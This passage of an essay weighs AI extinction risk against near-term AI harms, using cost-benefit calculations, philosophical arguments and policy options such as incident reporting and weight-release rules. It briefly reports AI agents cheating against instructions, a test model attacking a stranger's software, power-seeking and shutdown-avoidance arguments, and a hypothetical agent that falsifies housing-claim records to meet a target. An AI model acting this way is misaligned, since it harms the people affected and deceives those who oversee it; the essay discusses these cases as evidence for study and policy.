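The full version of gradual disempowerment is also hard for a sceptic to accept, because it assumes AI that does nearly all work better than people do. Someone who doesn't expect such AI can worry that office workers will lose bargaining power, or that a few companies will gain too much political influence, but not that humanity will become economically unnecessary.

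A sceptic can reasonably call the AISI incident an engineering failure, but engineers would still have to find out why the model attacked a stranger and how to stop it from doing so again. This is a large part of safety researchers' work, whatever they believe about existential risk. The only work a sceptic can consistently refuse to fund is on methods that would be useful only against a machine able to outwit everyone who oversees it.

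## How should the two concerns be weighed?

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

Research that would help only against a machine able to outwit its overseers may be worth funding even if such a machine is unlikely. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators forget this because the principle lacks a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

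His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed because of cold weather. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed. But one NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers.

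NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put the risk at about one in 100, and the shuttles eventually did slightly worse, with two losses in 135 flights. Price argues that if a danger to seven people deserved attention at those odds, a danger to eight billion deserves attention even if it is far less likely. He suggests using the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough standard.

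That standard is hard to apply to AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and Price doesn't say whether one in ten million should be the limit for each new model, for each year or for the whole of AI development. He also moves quickly from the highest risk people should accept to the lowest risk they should take seriously. These thresholds are different, since a patient can take the risk of an operation seriously and still have the operation.

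Price concedes another difference from *Challenger*. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they were worried about, and they could name the seal and the temperature at which it might fail. Researchers who fear extinction from AI can't be nearly so specific, and other leading researchers disagree with them. Following Price's advice to listen to the experts therefore requires knowing who the experts are. In Field's survey of AI experts, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", one of the main ideas behind the fear of extinction. The safety researchers knew the idea much better, but many of them probably went into safety because they were already worried.

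### Who has to prove their case

Price borrows an argument about the burden of proof from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wrote in 2007 that scientists should consider what will happen if they are wrong. Which side has to prove its case depends on which mistake would do more damage. An emergency department treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is far worse than a false alarm. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

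On this view, the editors of *Nature* needed very strong evidence before they told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and Price argues that they can't have had it. They dismissed the concerns of researchers as eminent as Stuart Russell without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, and likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. NASA at least had people whose job was to assess Boisjoly's warning. Price sees no institution doing that job for AI, so he thinks the responsibility falls on influential bodies such as *Nature*. He calls the editorial "little short of reckless".

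Douglas's principle helps the other side more than Price allows, though, because the damage from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. Banning a harmless model resembles convicting an innocent person much more than funding unnecessary research does, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for strong evidence suits bans better than research. The burden of proof therefore has to be set for each measure separately, rather than once for AI risk in general.

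### Attention and priority

Price's principle tells people when a risk deserves attention. It doesn't tell them whether that risk deserves money that could go to something else, and this needs much stronger evidence. The following example uses invented figures, and every one of them is an assumption:

- A programme costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the existing risk of extinction, so that a risk of 5% would fall to 4.95%.
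- Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people.
- Saving a life is worth $1 million.
- The same money could instead save people now, at a cost of either $5,000 or $50,000 each.

If the risk of extinction is *p*, the programme saves an average of 0.01 × *p* × 8.2 billion lives, which is 82 million × *p*. If a life is valued at $1 million, the programme is worth more than it costs when *p* is above about 0.012%, or roughly one in 8,200.

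However, if saving someone now costs $5,000, $10 billion would save 2 million people. The extinction programme would save more than that only if *p* is above about 2.4%. If saving someone now costs $50,000, the same money would save 200,000 people, and the extinction programme would save more if *p* is above about 0.24%. So a risk of 0.1% would easily deserve attention, but not priority over saving people now at either cost.

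The weakest assumption is that $10 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Nobody has measured anything of the kind, and the results change in proportion:

| Share of the risk that $10 billion removes | Programme breaks even at a risk of | Beats saving lives at $50,000 each above | Beats saving lives at $5,000 each above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0012% | 0.024% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.012% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
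| 0.1% | 0.12% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 24% | Never |

Raising the dollar value placed on a life to $10 million would make the programme break even at a tenth of the risk, but it wouldn't change the last two columns, because they compare lives with lives.

Charity evaluators estimate that preventing malaria in poor countries saves a life for roughly $5,000. Hardly any work on biased algorithms saves lives that cheaply, so someone who counts only deaths would have to put malaria ahead of most near-term AI harms and many projects on long-run risk.

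But many near-term harms aren't deaths, and the example leaves them out. A family that loses its home after a false accusation of fraud suffers serious harm even if everyone survives. To include such cases, someone has to decide how many of them are as bad as one death. If the answer is 100, then preventing one such case for $500 does as much good per dollar as saving a life for $50,000. People will disagree about that number, and surveying AI researchers can't settle it.

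### What experts think the risk is

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who received that wording. Other participants were randomly assigned one of two other wordings, and the median for each of the three was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

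Even the superforecasters' figure is about thirty times the 0.012% at which the programme in the example breaks even. If saving a life now costs $50,000, all three groups should prefer the extinction programme. If it costs $5,000, the AI researchers and the tournament's experts should still prefer it, but the superforecasters shouldn't. On these assumptions, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters affects how much priority the risk should get, but not whether it deserves attention.

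All these estimates rest on personal judgement, and the survey's 5% also covers outcomes in which people lose power but survive, so it overstates the chance of everyone dying. The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. Before the public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, probably because worried people are more likely to attend a talk about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the survey's question. These answers are hardly an independent check, because the models learned from what people have written.

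### Two cost-benefit studies

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the methods that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters together. The calculation goes like this:

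1. The programme costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Each American's chance of dying therefore falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves an average of 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The costs come at the start and the benefits perhaps only at the end, so Shulman and Thornley discount the benefits by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, which is comfortably more than the cost.

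About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is more realistic, in which case the benefits are more than five times the costs.

They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also can't be inferred from their total that the AI part pays for itself, since AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the spending and most of the rest goes on pandemics. On their valuation, though, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

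Passing this test is far from enough to justify priority over everything else. If the whole programme has a 0.1% chance of preventing 5 billion deaths, it saves an average of 5 million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by a transport department's standards, but sixteen times the cost of saving someone from malaria. If the programme instead reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost drops to $16,000 per person.

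The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In the baseline case of Jones's model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones then varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce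 it.

Jones's baseline recommendation, to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, is hard to reconcile with his own valuation. He values removing the entire removable half of the risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but the spending would total about 158% of a year's GDP and, in the model, remove only two thirds of that half. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years count as a cost, the baseline assumptions justify spending only when the risk is somewhere above 2%.

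That is far higher than 0.012%, mainly because Jones is much more pessimistic about what money can achieve. In his baseline, $10 billion removes only about 0.01% of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is about 0.14%, if $10 billion buys a fortieth of what their programme achieves. Price's slogan leaves out how much the money can achieve, and a particular way of spending it can be a waste even when the disaster is enormous and fairly likely.

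### Tiny chances and future people

If even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention, someone could demand almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. You are almost sure he is lying, but however sure you are, he can name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts.

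Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer about the risk as a whole, but people fund particular projects, which have a much smaller chance of preventing a disaster. If the risk is 1%, the programme in the example has one chance in 10,000 of preventing extinction, and a $1,000 donation towards it has one in 100 billion. Such a small chance doesn't by itself make the donation foolish, since people reason in much the same way when they each pay a little towards a flood barrier. The mugger is different because he has no evidence for his story and can keep raising the reward, whereas the population of the world is large but fixed.

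The number of lives at stake is far larger if people who don't exist yet count too. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives a rough calculation in which the Earth supports ten billion people for another billion years and 1% of them are new each year. Destroying the Earth would then mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives. With that number, the $10 billion programme in the example would break even at a risk of about one in 100 billion, so almost any story about extinction would justify the spending.

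The paper raises the question of who would be harmed by the loss of future lives. It suggests that people test their own views by comparing a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. Someone who finds the first far worse probably cares about the generations that would have followed, while someone who sees little difference cares mainly about the people who die. The paper proposes basing policy on the majority's view.

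Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't base their policy on the argument from future generations, because it could justify extreme measures. These include cutting pensions and medical care, paying researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and building sealed refuges whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Voters would soon remove a government that did all this. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much, and that governments could still fund refuges to the extent that living people were willing to pay for them.

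So the case for attention to extinction risk doesn't depend on valuing future generations. People who do value them have a further reason to prioritize preventing extinction, but many of their fellow taxpayers reject that reason.

### Thorstad's challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that even those who count future people overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, so surviving this one is worth *v*/*r*. A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. It is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*, which is at most the value of one century.

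The programme's value does not depend on the size of the risk, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also gives humanity a shorter expected future. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only about five centuries, compared with a thousand at 0.1%. Either way, the programme can be worth no more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but not an astronomical amount.

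The way to answer Thorstad's point is to argue that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be much safer once it has passed. This might be true of superintelligence if people have to solve the problem of controlling it only once. But that claim needs its own argument, and anyone who expects new technologies to keep bringing new dangers can't give this answer. Thorstad's point doesn't affect the example with 8.2 billion lives, which left out future people.

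*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also challenges a leading argument for existential risk from AI. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that it would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

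Supporters of the argument have tried to prove something like this mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among outcomes, most shuffles favour keeping options open, which usually means not being switched off. Thorstad objects that the number of possible goals is little evidence of which goals an AI system will acquire in training. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would favour robbing or blackmailing an old lady over helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean the person was close to being a criminal.

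That objection seems right, but another part of Thorstad's case is weaker. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers are poor evidence of how it will act. In 2026, agents in Sumer Vaid's experiments cheated even though their instructions forbade it, and a model in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute attacked a stranger's software project. These cases show that a good understanding of the rules isn't enough to ensure good behaviour. They don't fill the gap Thorstad identifies in the argument, because neither the agents nor the model was trying to disempower humanity.

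Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk should be as strong as the interest governments now take in it, whereas Price thinks a possible catastrophe deserves serious attention on much weaker evidence. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose Thorstad persuades someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 5% to 0.5%. In the original example, that is still forty times the programme's break-even level. The programme still does better than saving people at $50,000 each, but no longer better than saving them at $5,000. The risk is now a lower priority but still well worth attention. Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion about priorities when he says that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

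### Claims that don't add up

All these calculations add up benefits across people and compare the totals. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

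A family that a false accusation has driven into poverty could make a similar case. At a risk of 2.4%, the programme in the example lowers each person's chance of dying by about one in 4,000. Few people would say that this gives any one of them a stronger claim than the family. But a missed football match is trivial, while extinction kills everyone. If we look at what finally happens to each person rather than at their chances beforehand, the victims of a preventable extinction would have at least as serious a complaint as the family. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare chances or outcomes.

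The family's claim is strongest against the government that accused it. The government owes the family compensation and must stop making false accusations, even if the money would do more good elsewhere, just as a driver who injures a pedestrian can't give the compensation to a hospital instead. Once a government has met such obligations, it still has to decide how to spend the rest of its budget, and the number of people it could help then matters again.

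### How to divide the effort

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which about 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated 18 AI risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The researchers concluded that policy should balance its efforts across all types of risk, which they thought would make the dispute between near-term and long-term concerns unnecessary. The survey alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it didn't ask how much good more work on each risk would do. A risk may be likely and damaging even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

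A budget should be divided according to how much good the next dollar or staff member would do, which economists call the marginal return. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors. The first to audit lending software would do 10 units of good by going to the worst lender, the next would do 9, the next 8, and so on. The first to test advanced models for deception would do 6 units, the next 5, and so on. If all ten audited lenders, they would do 55 units of good, but if three of them tested models instead, the total would be 64. The regulator therefore does the most good by giving priority to near-term harms while still assigning some inspectors to the other problem.

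Jones builds the same pattern into his model. In his baseline case, spending a year's GDP lowers a 1% risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it only to 0.625%, because the easier part of the work is already done.

People look for neglected problems because of diminishing returns. If hardly anyone is working on something, the best opportunities are probably still available. This argument favoured work on long-run risk in 2014, when Stephen Hawking and his co-authors could find serious research on it only at a few small institutes. The argument is weaker now. According to Thorstad, the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million. Several governments also have institutes that test advanced models. Work on near-term harms gets more money than it did too, and nobody can tell from the totals alone where the next dollar would do more.

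Neglect can mislead people in other ways. A problem may be neglected because everyone who tried to solve it failed. Some work also needs a minimum number of people. One inspector testing models for deception achieves almost nothing, while a team of six achieves a lot, so the regulator should either hire all six or leave the job to someone else.

### Measures that serve both concerns

The conflict is smaller where one measure helps with both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked in May and June 2026 about the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction. People who disagree about extinction evidently agree that serious accidents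 are likely, and most ways of learning from accidents don't depend on who is right about extinction.

A duty to report incidents is the clearest case. Suppose a city uses an AI agent to process housing benefit claims and tells it to clear the backlog by the end of the month. The agent closes several hundred difficult claims without reading them and records them as withdrawn by the applicants. A clerk discovers this after some families have received eviction notices.

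If the law requires the city and the developer to report this, a regulator can warn every other city that uses the agent, and officials can reopen the claims before more families lose their homes. This helps the families even if superintelligence never arrives. Safety researchers also learn from the report that a model falsified records to meet a target, which is evidence they couldn't have got from a thought experiment. They can then check whether newer models do this too, and whether they do it more skilfully.

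Whether the report serves both purposes depends on how the law defines an incident. A law that covers only mass deaths or enormous financial losses would leave out the housing claims. One limited to harm to identifiable people would leave out the same behaviour if the clerk had noticed it before anyone was harmed. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

Outside audits can also serve both concerns, because an auditor with access to a model can test it for bias and for dangerous abilities. The tests need different skills, though, and an audit that covers only one concern could give false reassurance about the other. Whistleblower protection is simpler, because an employee who knows that a hiring tool rejects older applicants needs the same protection from dismissal as one who knows that the company concealed a failed safety test.

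Liability works better for near-term harms than for long-run risk. If a developer has to pay for the damage its product does, victims get compensation and the company has a reason to be careful. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing them, which is a good argument for moving the cost to the developer. But no court can award damages after an extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than any company owns. For long-run risk, liability helps mainly by making companies more careful about the smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe.

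### Measures that compete

Other measures, such as a rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models, help with one concern but make the other worse. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. A university team could then check whether the model treats speakers of some dialects worse than others, without asking the company's permission. A small hospital could run the model on its own computers, so that its patients' records stay in the building. But someone could also remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping to make a biological weapon, and the company couldn't take the weights back.

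A ban would prevent both the misuse and the independent checks. The government could restore some of those checks by requiring the company to give approved researchers access. This might satisfy the university team, but the hospital would still depend on the company, and a few companies would have more power over everyone else. So part of the conflict would remain however well the government drafted the rule.

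The decision should depend on how much danger this particular model adds. If equally capable weights are already public, a ban achieves little, and the university and the hospital still lose out. If the model is the first that could significantly help someone make a weapon, waiting is much easier to justify, because the company can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. Douglas's question about the consequences of error applies in both cases but has a different answer in each.

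### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps cooperate through what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same practical measure without settling their different reasons for it. For example, countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without first agreeing on where rights come from. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying argument has no prospect of ending soon.

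Suggested subjects for agreement include norms for publishing research that people could misuse, limits on military AI, and protection against disinformation and manipulation. Someone concerned about near-term harms may support a law against manipulative AI because companies use it to exploit their customers, while someone concerned about the distant future may support the same law for fear that a government could use such AI to make its own values permanent.

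Stix and Maas think a divided community has less influence, because politicians start to treat it as a collection of interest groups. They contrast the public quarrels among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s with the scientists who campaigned against anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Two or three chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and the United States left that treaty in 2002. But a legislator who hears experts contradict each other will plausibly find it easier to do nothing.

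Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposed agreement between the two camps. It could break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. Both camps might support audits, for instance, and then disagree about a model that passes every test for bias but shows signs of deceiving its testers. An early compromise could also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, people may agree only on wording, such as "developers should act responsibly", that commits nobody to any action. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to name specific measures, such as a certification scheme with a list of required tests.

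Their proposal also needs both sides to be willing to cooperate. Sætra and Danaher report that Emily Bender has said people concerned about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and that Timnit Gebru links their ideas to eugenics. Someone who shares these views may think that even a useful joint campaign would give the other side undeserved respectability.

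### Treating AI like any other risk

Sætra and Danaher propose using the methods that companies already use to manage risk. A company typically places each risk on a matrix of likelihood and impact. In their illustration, biased decisions are extremely likely and have a lower impact than extinction, while a runaway AI is unlikely and has a very high impact. Two principles then guide the response. Proportionality means that effort should match the level of risk, and alignment means that responses to different risks should fit together.

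They give the example of a chemical company that uses a lot of energy. One executive is worried about spills, and another about whether the company can survive in its present form as the world cuts its carbon emissions. A competent board would prevent spills this year and also begin to change the business, rather than ask the two executives to argue over which problem was real.

This is sensible, and it would remove a good deal of pointless argument. A critic of extinction talk could say that the other side has placed a risk too high on the matrix, and people could discuss that claim. But the two sides disagree most about the probabilities, which the matrix doesn't supply. The matrix is also too coarse to decide priorities. A 0.38% risk and a 3% risk would probably both be marked "unlikely", although in the worked example they can lead to opposite decisions about where to spend the money.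 And critics who regard arguments about risk as political won't accept a matrix as a neutral starting point.

Another weakness of the comparison with a company is that the two executives answer to the same board, which can hear them both and set a budget. Nobody has that authority over AI companies, regulators, foundations and universities in different countries. An AI company that accepts a small risk of extinction also imposes it on everyone else, whereas a chemical company that accepts a risk to its business model is mostly gambling with its own future.
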